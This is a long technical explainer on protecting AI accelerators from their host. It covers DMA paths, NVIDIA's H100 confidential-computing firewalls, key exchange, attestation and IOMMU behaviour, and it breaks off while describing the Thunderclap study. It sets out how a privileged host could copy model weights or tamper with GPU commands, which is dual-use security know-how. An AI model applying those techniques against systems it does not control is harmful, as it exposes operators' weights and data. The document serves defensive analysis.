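# Isolating AI accelerators from their host: protected memory, DMA blocking and policy the host cannot override

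## How a host controls an accelerator, and what isolation has to stop

An AI accelerator is a chip that carries out the large matrix calculations of machine learning faster than a general-purpose processor can. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind; others include Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and the neural processing units (NPUs) in many phones. An accelerator depends on a host computer to load its programs, supply its data and collect its results. The host does this through its central processor (CPU), firmware, operating system and hypervisor (the program that divides one machine into several virtual ones). Ordinarily, the host has complete authority over the chip, so anyone who controls the host can copy a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or change what the chip computes.

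Isolation takes away part of the host's authority. An isolated accelerator blocks the host from some of its memory and restricts the copying of data in and out. More ambitious designs add host-proof policy, meaning rules about the accelerator's use that nobody can change or switch off from the host without being detected. But the host needs most of its powers for ordinary work, such as loading programs, allocating memory and starting transfers, and each of these could also be used to get around the isolation.

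### How the two sides work together

Most server accelerators connect to the CPU through PCI Express (PCIe), the general-purpose bus that network cards and disks also use. Many also have a direct link, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, to neighbouring accelerators, so that several chips can share one large model. Data-centre GPUs have their own memory, but some smaller chips, including Arm's GPUs, share main memory with the CPU. In *SoK*, a survey of 51 designs for protected accelerators, Wang, Huang and colleagues judge the chips that share memory easier for a hostile operating system to attack.

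The CPU reaches the accelerator by memory-mapped input/output (MMIO), in which certain addresses lead across the bus to the device instead of to the host's own memory. A base address register (BAR) on the device defines each window of these addresses. *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*, by Miller, Henderson and Jelinek in the Linux documentation, describes how the operating system reads the window's bus address from the BAR and converts it to a CPU address, which the device's driver then maps into its own address space. The CPU can then access the device with ordinary read and write instructions. Some windows lead to the accelerator's memory as well as to its control registers. According to NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA*, the smallest window usable for this on its Kepler GPUs was 256 MB, and on some data-centre cards the window is 16 GB or larger.

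Bulk data travels by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes memory without the CPU handling each transfer. Many hosts have an IOMMU, a unit between devices and memory that translates and checks the addresses devices use.

Commands take a longer route, which Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) traced on an NVIDIA A40 GPU in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*. One part of the driver runs inside the application and turns its requests into hardware commands. The other part runs in the operating system's kernel and does work that needs privilege, such as mapping memory. The application's part writes commands into a buffer, adds an entry with the buffer's address and length to a ring-shaped queue, and writes the number of the queue's channel to a "doorbell" register through a BAR. The GPU then fetches the entry, follows the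 address to the commands and passes them to its compute and copy engines. *VUDA* (2026), a paper on sharing one GPU between several jobs, also describes the driver as managing the channels and their state while the GPU does the scheduling and fetching. On the A40 machine, the queue was in GPU memory but the commands were in host memory, so the GPU fetched its commands from memory the host could rewrite.

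### One inference job without protection

Suppose a company rents a GPU server to run a language model. The server is a privileged host, meaning its operator, or an intruder, controls the firmware, operating system and hypervisor.

The application first loads the weights from disk into host memory. Even an encrypted file must be decrypted before use. The operating system can read the memory of any program it runs, so whoever controls the host could steal the weights before the accelerator starts work.

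The driver then creates a context for the job, a private address space on the GPU. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018), an early design for a protected GPU, describes how the driver sets this up by writing page tables through the BARs. These tables translate the job's addresses into physical locations in GPU memory. A hostile driver can map the same physical memory into a second channel of its own and read the job's data.

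Next, the weights move to the GPU. The application's software places them in a DMA buffer in host memory, and a command gives the copy engine a source and a destination. The weights are in plaintext both in the buffer and on the PCIe bus, so the host can copy or alter them in the buffer, and someone with a probe on the bus can record them in transit. The GPU programs that will do the arithmetic take the same route, so the host can also replace a program without changing the weights.

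On the machine that Yan and colleagues studied, the driver put the data for transfers below 24 KiB directly in the command stream. A user's prompt of 2,000 tokens, at eight bytes each, takes up 16,000 bytes, so a host that read only the command buffers on that machine would have obtained the prompt.

To start the computation, the application sends a command with the address of the GPU program, its entry point, the number of threads and the parameters. Volos and colleagues point out that an adversary who controls the system software also controls these values. Wang and colleagues add that the attacker can tamper with the schedule by reordering, replaying or dropping tasks, or by ending them early. A changed pointer could make a language model answer from different weights, and the customer would see only plausible text.

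While the GPU computes, the weights, prompt and intermediate results sit unencrypted in its memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security study of NVIDIA's protection features, states that when those features are off, host administrators can freely read and modify the GPU's registers and memory through the BARs.

The output goes back through host memory. The GPU signals that it has finished by writing an agreed value to an agreed address. A host that writes this value itself can make the application collect the output buffer before the GPU has filled it. Afterwards the driver frees the GPU memory, but unless something erases that memory, the weights stay there and the next program can read them.

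None of this requires a bug. In a performance study, Yan and colleagues used ordinary kernel privileges to modify the kernel part of the driver so that the CPU froze the application each time it rang the doorbell. They read the complete command stream while the application was frozen. They also bypassed NVIDIA's software by writing their own commands straight into the buffers and ringing the doorbell themselves, and the GPU carried out those commands. A hostile operator has the same privileges on a rented machine.

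### Four access paths

That job leaves four routes open, and a scheme that closes one may not close the others.

On the *BAR path*, the CPU reads or writes accelerator memory directly through a window. No program on the accelerator takes part, so nothing running there can block the access. Making the window smaller than the memory adds little protection, because some of NVIDIA's BARs can be mapped to arbitrary parts of device memory, according to its documentation.

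The *copy-engine path* uses the accelerator's own DMA engine. The host submits a command with a source in accelerator memory and a destination in host memory, and the engine copies the data. Closing the BARs to the weights doesn't stop this, because the read comes from inside the chip. The copy takes the host little effort. One command stream that Yan and colleagues captured moved 64 MB with 15 four-byte entries. The copy engine reached about 22 GiB per second, and if it runs equally fast outbound, it could copy out the A40's 48 GB of memory in roughly two seconds.

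On the *host-memory path*, the accelerator reads or writes host memory. It must do so to fetch commands and input, but a malicious GPU program or altered firmware could use the same access to read other programs' secrets. The IOMMU exists partly to guard against this. As Miller and colleagues describe it, a driver asks the operating system for a mapping, and the operating system sets up the IOMMU and returns an address for the device to use. Because the host configures the IOMMU, it protects the host from its devices but does not protect the accelerator from a privileged host.

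The *peer path* leads from another device into accelerator memory. A PCIe device can send reads to a neighbour's BAR addresses as it would to system memory. Operators routinely use this to avoid a copy through host memory. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client* describes a driver module that gives network adapters direct read and write access to GPU memory. Weights could leave over the network this way without passing through the CPU or its memory. According to NVIDIA's general guide, the feature works only with the IOMMU disabled or passing addresses through unchanged, so a fast cluster may have given up address translation for speed. Links between accelerators, such as NVLink, are also peer paths, and a firewall on the PCIe side does not cover them.

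### What isolation promises

Security engineers distinguish three properties. Confidentiality means unauthorised parties cannot read the data. Integrity means they cannot change data or code, or replay an old but genuine message, without detection. Availability means the system keeps working when its users need it.

Isolation schemes are meant to provide only the first two. The reason, according to Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, a threat model for Linux developers, is that the host keeps full control of processor time, memory and network bandwidth and can withhold them at any moment. An accelerator's owner can also cut its power, which isolation cannot prevent.

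The host's ability to cut power hardly matters for keeping weights secret, since a chip without power leaks nothing over the bus. It matters more for policy the host is not supposed to override. Cutting power cannot break the rule "run only with a valid licence", because an unpowered chip does not run. But it can defeat a rule that the chip must report its activity every day, unless whoever receives the reports treats a missing one as a violation.

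### Three grades of adversary

Whether a protection holds depends on who is attacking. The weakest attacker here is an *ordinary user program* with no special privileges, such as one belonging to another customer on the same server. Page tables and separate GPU contexts are meant to contain it. On an unprotected GPU, though, the host's driver maintains those barriers, so they are reliable only if the host is.

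A *privileged host* is a much stronger adversary. In the threat model Gu and colleagues describe for NVIDIA's protected mode, it can control the boot firmware, operating system, hypervisor and attached devices, and can watch and alter traffic between the CPU and GPU. It can also install different firmware on the GPU, or detach the GPU and assign it to another virtual machine. These capabilities are the same whether the operator is dishonest or an intruder has taken the operator's place.

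The strongest attacker is an *owner with physical access*, who has all the software privileges and can also open the case. The sources disagree about what protection should cover. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a reference paper from an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, counts basic physical attacks as in scope, including monitoring a bus, extracting data from chilled memory chips and plugging an attack device into a PCIe port. It excludes invasive work such as scraping a chip or probing it with an electron microscope. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets. A vendor's own exclusions are the safer guide to what a product promises, because the consortium's scope statement does not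 bind vendors and the consortium itself concedes that coverage varies between chips.

Accelerators have one physical advantage over CPUs. Volos and colleagues treat GPU memory as trustworthy because it sits in the same package as the GPU, joined to it by silicon connections that are extremely hard to tap. A CPU's memory, by contrast, is connected by exposed wires on the circuit board.

ANSSI also lists the manufacturer and its suppliers as possible attackers. Vendors design their schemes on the assumption that these parties are honest, because everyone else relies on the manufacturer's keys. The agency concludes that the technology is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. Its assessment is mainly about CPUs, but NVIDIA's GPU protection has the same weakness because it works only with a protected CPU.

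### Trusted hardware and its terms

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor whose code and data are protected from the rest of the machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires a TEE to prevent outsiders from viewing its data or altering its data or code. The consortium requires the protection to be in hardware because any layer of software can be attacked from the layer beneath it.

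A confidential VM is a TEE that contains a whole virtual machine. The CPU encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the hypervisor does not have, so the hypervisor can start and stop the VM but cannot read its memory. Devices cannot read the encrypted memory either, so the VM usually passes data to them through a staging buffer (also called a bounce buffer), an area of shared, untrusted host memory. The VM encrypts the data separately before putting it there. This is sufficient for a disk or a network card, which only stores ciphertext or passes it on, but a GPU has to compute on plaintext. The GPU therefore needs a key to decrypt the data from the staging buffer, and memory that the host cannot reach to hold the decrypted data. NVIDIA calls this memory the compute protected region.

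The customer, who may be far away, needs to know that these protections are switched on. A root of trust, meaning fixed hardware and keys built into the chip, checks the first firmware to run, which then checks the next. The chip can then produce an attestation, a signed report of its hardware, firmware and settings. The customer checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, compares the report with expected values, and only then releases the key to the weights. A valid attestation identifies the firmware but cannot show that it is free of bugs.

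The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Its size matters because a flaw in any part can defeat the protection. In NVIDIA's design it includes the entire confidential VM because, as Gu and colleagues note, the VM holds the sensitive data before it reaches the GPU and has full privileges to configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks the CPU's protection of the VM therefore does not have to attack the GPU.

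### Kinds of evidence

The public evidence on accelerator isolation is uneven. Design documents and specifications show the intended behavior and the attackers considered, but they cannot show that a chip actually behaves that way, and those for commercial GPUs omit a good deal.

Research prototypes show that a design can work and give some idea of its overhead. Volos and colleagues had no GPU with the features they proposed, so they emulated those features on existing cards. This is evidence that the design is feasible, but it does not test finished silicon. Such work is often hard to check, since Wang and colleagues found released source code for only 12 of the 51 designs they examined.

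Measurements on shipped products address the question more directly, but each applies only to the configuration tested. Gu and colleagues tested NVIDIA's H100 with one firmware version and two driver versions, and they could not test protection across several GPUs because their platform did not support it. Where they could not inspect NVIDIA's software, they offered reasoned speculation and labelled it as such.

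One successful attack refutes the claim that a protection holds against that adversary on that version, so it can settle a question that other evidence leaves open. The vendor may later fix the flaw if a software change is enough. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the protection works, since another team may succeed with more time or a better probe.

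## How a GPU closes its memory to the host: the design documents

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode is the best documented commercial attempt to close an accelerator's memory to its host. NVIDIA introduced it in 2023 on the H100, a Hopper-generation data-centre GPU. The mode combines the compute protected region on the GPU with a confidential VM on the CPU. NVIDIA has published white papers, slides and release notes but keeps most of the firmware closed. Gu and colleagues worked out some of the missing details by instrumenting the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver and comparing what they saw with the company's patents.

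### From film playback to the H100

The idea grew out of a film-playback feature that stops users from copying decoded frames. NVIDIA's GPUs can set aside a video protected region in their memory for this purpose. Any engine (a unit of the chip with one job, such as arithmetic or copying) that reads from this region faults if it then tries to write outside it. The one exception is a secured display engine, which can send frames to the HDMI or DisplayPort output. The program that handles the frames doesn't need to be trusted, because it can't leak them by writing them outside the region.

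NVIDIA's engineers saw that new firmware could apply a similar rule to computation on the A100, a GPU of the earlier Ampere generation, and called the result Ampere Protected Memory. Only SEC2, a security microcontroller, could both read the protected memory and write outside it, and it encrypted everything it wrote outside. According to Microsoft, which offered the feature in a private preview on its Azure cloud from 2022, the GPU driver checked the chip's attestation report and agreed a session key with SEC2. The driver then encrypted each transfer, and SEC2 decrypted the incoming data into the protected memory.

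This protection kept data confidential but not code, and it guaranteed the integrity of neither, so a hostile host could still interfere with the computation. According to *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a talk by engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), the Azure preview used a "Trusted Launch" VM, which records what software it booted, rather than a confidential VM. A privileged host could therefore also have read the weights in the VM's memory before they reached the GPU.

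Full protection needed new hardware, which the engineers requested late in the H100's development. NVIDIA released the mode as an early-access feature in July 2023. It later made the mode generally available, for one GPU per VM, with version 12.4 of CUDA, its platform for GPU programs. The mode requires a CPU that can run confidential VMs, using AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX.

### Secure boot

Three microcontrollers on the H100 share the security work. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) boots first and checks the firmware for the next stage. The GPU System Processor (GSP) runs the GPU's control software, which initialises the chip and manages its resources. SEC2 now decrypts and verifies data and commands from the confidential VM.

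An NVIDIA engineer wrote on the company's forum that the boot order is FSP, then GSP, then SEC2. Some boards also have an external root of trust, a Microchip CEC1736 controller, which boots before all three. On those boards, both the controller and the FSP's boot ROM (code fixed in the silicon) authenticate the FSP's firmware, so altered firmware flashed onto the card has to pass both checks.

Gu and colleagues traced how the GSP's firmware is loaded by studying the driver. NVIDIA ships this firmware with the driver so that a software update can replace it. In confidential mode the driver runs inside the VM, but it places the firmware images in unprotected system memory, where a privileged host could alter them. The driver then sends the FSP the first image's address, hash, public key and signature. The FSP copies the image and verifies the signature. Once running, this code reserves GPU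 memory, copies the main control program there and validates it before starting it. Because both stages copy the code before checking it, changing the original in system memory after it has been copied has no effect.

These checks keep the host's own firmware off the chip, but they do not protect against a mistake in firmware that NVIDIA has signed, because that firmware would still pass every check.

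### Closing the region

Firmware sets up the barrier while the GPU is still cut off from the host. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, it wipes the GPU's memory and state, then configures the firewalls, and only then enables the PCIe connection. Whichever mode the GPU is entering, the BARs stay completely blocked until the wipe has finished, so the host can't read a previous customer's data.

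Most of the GPU's memory goes into the protected region. A small part stays open to the outside and holds encrypted command buffers and, for some multi-GPU transfers, encrypted staging buffers. The barrier around the region has several parts:

- A *PCIe firewall* stops the CPU from reading or writing the region through a BAR.
- An *NVLink firewall* stops neighbouring GPUs from reaching the region over their direct links.
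- The *BAR0 decoupler* is a filter on the GPU's control registers, which the host normally reaches through the window called BAR0.

The host still needs some registers to manage the GPU, for example to reset it. The decoupler therefore leaves the host a limited set and hides those that could compromise the customer's data or computation. NVIDIA does not document what most of the remaining registers do, and a scan by Gu and colleagues found about a thousand that still returned values.

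NVIDIA closed some other routes by dropping features. In this mode, its GPUs do not support PCIe transfers between neighbouring GPUs. NVIDIA's operations guide (2025) also lists as unsupported GPUDirect RDMA, which gives network adapters direct access to GPU memory. A cluster that relies on it must send that traffic another way.

Servers also have a management controller with its own network connection, which lets technicians control a machine even when its operating system is down. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, state that the GPU blocks every path from this controller to customer data and lets it read only basic information about the card's health. The GPU also disables its JTAG debugging port, as well as its performance counters, because the counts could reveal what a program is doing.

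The data inside the region stays in plaintext, so the GPU can compute at full speed. The H100's memory is in the same package as the processor, and NVIDIA treats it as secure against "everyday physical attack tools" in a blog post on the H100. But the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, whose memory chips are outside the package, encrypts traffic to them, according to the August release notes for NVIDIA's R580 driver (NVIDIA, 2025).

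### What each engine may do

Firewalls against outside requests leave the copy-engine path open. The H100 closes it with a stricter version of the video rule.

Compute engines, which run the customer's GPU programs, can access only memory inside the protected region. If one tries to reach memory outside it, the GPU's memory management unit blocks the access and raises a fault. Blocking writes prevents leaks, and blocking reads keeps programs from taking in values that the host has altered.

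Copy engines have to cross the boundary to bring in the job's data and take out its results. A copy engine's hardware encrypts data before moving it out of the region. It decrypts data coming in and checks that nobody has changed it. The engine may copy plaintext only when the source and destination are both inside the region or both outside it.

A command to copy the weights to host memory would therefore produce ciphertext that the host has no key to decrypt. This holds even if the command comes from a faulty or malicious program within the customer's own job. The protection does not depend on the program being trustworthy, as long as the GPU's memory management unit and copy engines work as designed and the host cannot reconfigure them.

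The CPU also restricts the GPU to pages of the VM's memory that the VM has marked as shared, which is why the staging buffer is needed. A newer scheme for direct trusted DMA would remove that need.

### Agreeing on keys

The VM and the GPU need shared keys, but the host carries every message between them. They establish the keys with the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry protocol for authenticating a device and setting up a secure session with it. The driver in the VM starts the session, and software on the GSP responds.

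The session uses a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each side picks a secret number and sends the other a value calculated from it. Each side then combines its own secret with the value it receives, and both get the same master secret. An eavesdropper who sees both values cannot feasibly calculate it from them. An active attacker could still impersonate the GPU, so the VM also needs proof that it is talking to a genuine chip.

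On the H100, the driver and GPU derive 44 working keys from the master secret, by the count in Gu and colleagues' list:

- Six protect communication with the GSP, including control commands, small memory transfers and reports of memory faults.
- Six protect data and commands sent to SEC2. There are none for traffic from SEC2 back to the VM, because this version of SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt.
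- Thirty-two protect the copy engines. There are eight logical copy engines, and each has separate keys for incoming and outgoing data, and for application and kernel use.

AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts a message and detects changes to it, protects bulk data. Here it takes the message, a 256-bit key and a 96-bit initialisation vector (IV), a number that changes with each message so that identical messages produce different ciphertext. It outputs the ciphertext and an authentication tag, a short value that nobody can feasibly forge without the key.

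### A block of weights goes in and a result comes out

Suppose an application in a confidential VM needs to load a 64 MB block of a language model's weights, and the driver has assigned the transfer to logical copy engine 3. The driver in the VM and the copy engine share two keys. NVIDIA's software calls the key for data entering the GPU `lce3_h2d_user` (for "host to device") and the key for data leaving it `lce3_d2h_user`. The driver and the copy engine also keep matching IV counters for each direction.

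1. The CPU reads the plaintext weights from the VM's private memory. It encrypts them with the incoming key and the current incoming IV, then writes the ciphertext and tag to the staging buffer. The VM advances its incoming counter.
2. The copy engine fetches the ciphertext across PCIe. It does not accept an IV from the sender but uses the value of its own counter.
3. The copy engine calculates the tag for itself. If it matches, the decrypted weights go into the protected region and the GPU advances its counter. If it does not, the transfer fails with an error.
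4. The compute engines run the model on the plaintext weights and leave the result in the protected region.
5. The copy engine encrypts the result with the outgoing key and IV and writes it to the staging buffer. It also sends an encrypted signal that the work is complete.
6. The driver checks the tag, decrypts the result into the VM's private memory and advances its outgoing counter.

The host can read and alter the staging buffer throughout, but it gains little by doing this. If it flips one bit of the encrypted weights, the tag no longer matches. If it resends old ciphertext or swaps two blocks, the check fails because the ciphertext doesn't match the GPU's current counter. If it sends an old result back to the GPU as new input, the check fails because the two directions use different keys. The host can still discard the data, since the mode does not guarantee availability.

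Part of this example is inferred. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA fetch the application keys for the copy engines and intercepted CUDA's calls to encryption routines, but they could not follow the transfer through the rest of CUDA because NVIDIA does not publish the source code.

The IV counters also limit how many messages a key can encrypt. AES-GCM becomes unsafe if the same key and IV encrypt two different messages, so a key has to be replaced before its IVs run out. NVIDIA's R580 release notes warn that running out of IVs will crash an application in one of its multi-GPU modes. Evidently only part of the 96-bit IV counts messages, since a full 96-bit counter would last more than two trillion years at a billion messages a second. The notes recommend replacing keys often, but at that date neither this mode nor Blackwell GPUs supported key replacement. In the multi-GPU mode, the customer had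 to restart the whole VM to get new keys.

### Getting commands past the firewall

The copy engines also need commands. An ordinary driver puts these in shared memory, which the host can access, so in confidential mode the command queues must move into the protected region, where the CPU cannot write.

Gu and colleagues worked out how NVIDIA solves this for the part of the driver that manages unified memory (a single address space covering CPU and GPU memory). The driver first sends SEC2 a fixed set of commands. It does not encrypt them, because they contain no secrets, but it signs them with a key that only the VM and SEC2 share. SEC2 verifies the signature and uses the commands to set up 16 *work launch channels* inside the protected region.

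Each launch channel alternates between two batches of commands. The first never changes and only fetches the second from the staging buffer and decrypts it into the protected region. The second decrypts the commands for the task and starts them on another copy engine. A companion channel then returns the launch channel to the first batch for the next task. The VM can submit new work by writing ciphertext to shared memory, and the host cannot read or rewrite the commands.

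Gu and colleagues found that some of SEC2's queue pointers and completion signals are unprotected in shared memory, but the signatures should still stop SEC2 from running altered commands.

### The attestation report

These measures protect the customer only if the VM is communicating with a genuine GPU in the right mode. NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the fuses of each H100. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the company keeps the matching public key and, during manufacture, destroys every copy of the private key outside the chip.

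The GPU signs reports with an attestation key rather than directly with this identity key. It derives the attestation key from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of its firmware, then uses the identity key to certify the attestation key. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if the measured code or setting changes.

Software called a verifier requests the report. It may run inside the confidential VM or as a remote service, and NVIDIA offers both. The check has four main stages:

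1. The verifier sends a fresh random number of at least 128 bits, which the GPU includes in its report. An old report will not contain the right number.
2. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The driver supplies part of this chain, so the verifier substitutes its own copy of the root in case the driver is compromised. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates have been revoked.
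3. The verifier checks the report's signature.
4. The verifier compares the report's 64 measurement records with the values NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware version.

According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the measurements cover the fuse settings that control debugging, the signatures of loaded firmware, the state of the PCIe firewall and the confidential computing mode. The chip can extend a stored measurement by combining it with a new one, so later software cannot simply overwrite the record of earlier states.

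NVIDIA's engineers chose to measure only the registers they judged important for security, because hashing every register and all of the GPU's memory would produce too many legitimate values to compare. Some entries, such as security events and the user's own policies, have no published reference value, so the customer has to decide whether they are acceptable.

If the checks pass, the verifier or the customer sets the GPU to "ready" and the driver starts accepting CUDA programs. A remote customer also needs evidence about the CPU. On Azure, an agent in the VM can add the GPU's measurements to those of the VM's virtual security chip, so the customer can check both together before releasing the key to the weights. An attacker who can forge or relay a valid report can bypass the whole procedure.

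### The mode bit and the reset

The host decides whether a GPU starts in confidential mode. The card stores this setting in a small memory chip, and the host can change it with a command over PCIe or through the server's management controller. A privileged host therefore seems able to switch off the protection easily.

However, the new setting has no effect until the host resets the GPU. Nertney describes a lock that blocks access to the GPU's memory during the reset until firmware has wiped that memory. The reset also clears the registers, session keys and other secrets. If the host turns off confidential mode while a model is loaded, the model is therefore erased before the host can access the GPU's memory.

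After a customer's VM and its driver shut down, the GPU locks until the next reset, and firmware wipes it on the next boot. The GPU allows only one driver session per boot. If the driver exits by accident, the customer loses the session and needs a reset, so NVIDIA tells customers to keep the driver loaded even when the GPU is idle. When a program frees memory during a session, the driver sends signed commands to SEC2, which overwrites that memory with zeros.

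A third setting, DevTools, is for developers who need to measure performance. NVIDIA's descriptions of it differ. Nertney calls it full confidential mode except for the data paths that the developer tools need, but according to the slides and NVIDIA's blog post, the security protections are off. A customer should assume that they are off.

In DevTools mode, the GPU is already marked "ready", which NVIDIA's release notes list as a known issue. A VM that skips attestation and checks only the ready setting could therefore send its weights to an unprotected GPU. The attestation report shows the mode, and the standard check fails.

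The host can therefore change the confidential mode setting, but not without erasing the customer's data, and it cannot hide the change from a customer who checks. This protection works well when the host and the customer are different parties. If the server's owner is also the customer, the design does not force them to turn the mode on.

### Several GPUs, Blackwell and Rubin

Large models need more than one GPU, and NVIDIA has often published multi-GPU designs that its products did not yet support. In the 2023 slides, GPUs in the same VM would share a key for NVLink. The sending GPU would encrypt its data and write it to a staging buffer in the receiving GPU's unprotected memory. The receiving GPU would then decrypt the data into its own protected region.

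Protected PCIe, the multi-GPU mode that NVIDIA later released for Hopper, works differently. One confidential VM receives all eight GPUs in a server and the four NVLink switches that connect them. The mode still encrypts traffic to the CPU, but not traffic between the GPUs. An AI-generated summary of NVIDIA's announcement gives performance as the reason for removing NVLink encryption. Assigning all the GPUs to one VM keeps other customers off the links, and the attestation now also covers the switches. But anyone who could tap the links or compromise a switch might still read or alter the data.

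Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has encryption hardware for NVLink. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, it runs at close to the link's full speed. Sources conflict on when customers could first use it. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one VM with encrypted NVLink as currently supported. NVIDIA's release notes from the same month allowed only one GPU per VM and described the limit as temporary. NVIDIA's operations guide, first released that November, still listed the limit for this mode.

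Support seems to have arrived with the next driver series. A user in the forum thread reported eight-GPU B200 systems working with driver 590 and "full NVLink encryption". A 2026 preview of NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software also lists the newer B300, with either one GPU or several per VM. Gu and colleagues, citing the notes for driver 590, report that transfers to the CPU still depended on staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell.

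The 2023 slides also described a plan to divide one GPU into several isolated parts for different confidential VMs, but the operations guide still listed this kind of partitioning as unsupported in late 2025.

NVIDIA says its next generation, Rubin, extends confidential computing to a full rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which has 72 GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's own Vera CPUs. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus as well as the NVLink network. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, an NVIDIA representative said in a briefing that the Vera CPU's own confidential computing feature made this possible. Customers would then depend on NVIDIA for both the CPU and the GPU, whereas Hopper customers also had to trust AMD or Intel. These product announcements list the parts that NVIDIA intends to protect but do not explain the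 boot process, keys or firewalls as the Hopper documents do.

| GPU and mode | Protection | GPUs per VM | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, Ampere Protected Memory | Data confidentiality only, in preview | Up to four on Azure | Other GPUs blocked from the protected region |
| H100 and H200, single GPU | Data and code, confidentiality and integrity | One | None |
| H100 and H200, Protected PCIe | As above, except on links between GPUs | Eight | Unencrypted |
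| B200 | As for a single H100 | One in August 2025; eight by a later user report | Encrypted in hardware |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Announced for the full rack | Not specified in the announcements | Encrypted, according to VentureBeat |

### Other vendors

Other companies' work is harder to compare because much of it puts the barrier outside the GPU. AMD documents SEV-SNP, which protects a VM on its CPUs, and SEV-TIO, which lets such a VM admit a trusted device. Neither is enough to close an AMD GPU's memory to the host, since the device has to provide its own protection.

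Amazon Web Services (AWS) relies mainly on its Nitro system, which moves virtualisation work onto separate cards and is designed to prevent AWS operators from accessing customers' machines. This restricts the host but leaves the accelerator largely unchanged. Google has described a sealed environment for running its Gemini models on TPUs in its Private AI Compute service, but Google both designs the chip and operates the service. Researchers at Huawei have published a design for the company's Ascend chips in which the host is untrusted, so its aim is closer to NVIDIA's. However, a published research design is weaker evidence than documentation for a product that customers can test.

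### What the closed firmware hides

NVIDIA's documents disagree about which processor in the H100 sets up confidential mode and performs attestation. It is the FSP according to the 2023 talk and SEC2 according to NVIDIA's patents. Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA moved these functions from one processor to the other, and they argue that the difference does not affect security because the customer has to trust both. The difference would still matter to an auditor, who would need to know which code can use the identity key and how much of that code there is.

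Attestation cannot show the customer whether the firmware configures the firewalls correctly in every case, because the customer cannot read the attested firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that "immutability and formal verification" provide the foundation for a root of trust. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. Their paper contains no such proof and does not identify which parts of the GPU NVIDIA has verified.

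NVIDIA also encrypts the firmware, a practice that Nertney dates to the T4, a GPU two generations before the H100. The stated purpose is to make it harder for attackers to search the code for weaknesses. Encryption also makes that search harder for independent researchers, who have to test the barrier from the outside.

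## What DMA protections block: the specifications

A GPU's firewalls control access to its memory. Hardware on the host's side of the bus, chiefly the IOMMU, controls which parts of the host's memory the GPU can reach. Engineers designed the IOMMU to protect a host from untrusted devices, whereas the problem here is protecting the accelerator from the host. Confidential VMs add checks that the hypervisor should not be able to change. CPU makers are now extending those checks so that a VM and a GPU can use each other's memory directly.

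### How an IOMMU handles a request

A DMA request from a PCIe device carries the device's ID and an address, and it is either a read or a write. The IOMMU uses the ID to find that device's page tables. Memory is divided into pages, usually 4 KiB (4,096 bytes), and the tables have an entry for each page the device may use. Each entry gives the page's physical location and the kinds of access allowed.

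Suppose a host has a network card and a GPU, and the card needs one page for incoming packets. The operating system picks the physical page that starts at 0x8A2F3000. It adds an entry to the card's table so that the device address 0x10000000 leads to that page, and adds nothing to the GPU's table. Both devices then send a request for the same address:

| Device | Request | Entry in the device's table | Result |
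|---|---|---|---|
| Network card | Write to 0x10000040 | Physical page 0x8A2F3000, read and write | The data goes to 0x8A2F3040 |
| GPU | Read from 0x10000040 | None | The IOMMU blocks the read and records a fault |

The last three hexadecimal digits give the position within the page, so the IOMMU keeps them and replaces the rest. The GPU can't bypass this translation by requesting the physical address, 0x8A2F3040, because the IOMMU looks up that number in the GPU's table too and finds no entry.

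The IOMMU caches recent translations. When the operating system removes a translation, it must also make the IOMMU discard the cached copy, or the device can keep using the page. Some devices also cache translations themselves, through a PCIe feature called Address Translation Services (ATS). These devices get a translation from the IOMMU once, then mark later requests as already translated. An ordinary IOMMU may let marked requests through without another lookup, so a malicious device could put any physical address in them.

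### Why this does not protect the GPU

The IOMMU in this example protects the host's memory from the GPU. It does not stop the CPU from reading the GPU's own memory through a BAR, because that request travels from the CPU to the GPU and the IOMMU does not check it.

An IOMMU also doesn't stop the GPU from sending data out, because the host normally writes the IOMMU's tables. A privileged host can add an entry for page 0x8A2F3000 to the GPU's table and order the copy engine to write a model's weights there. The IOMMU will translate the address and let the write through. Turning on IOMMUs therefore protects a cloud provider's servers and other customers from a malicious GPU program, but the provider can still read whatever an unprotected GPU holds.

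### Thunderclap

Even in its intended role, an IOMMU depends on the operating system to use it well. Markettos, Rothwell, Gutstein and colleagues tested this in *Thunderclap* (2019). They programmed a circuit board to behave like an Intel network card, so that operating systems would load the usual driver and share the same memory with it as with a real card. They then had the fake card misuse that memory on Windows, macOS, Linux and FreeBSD.

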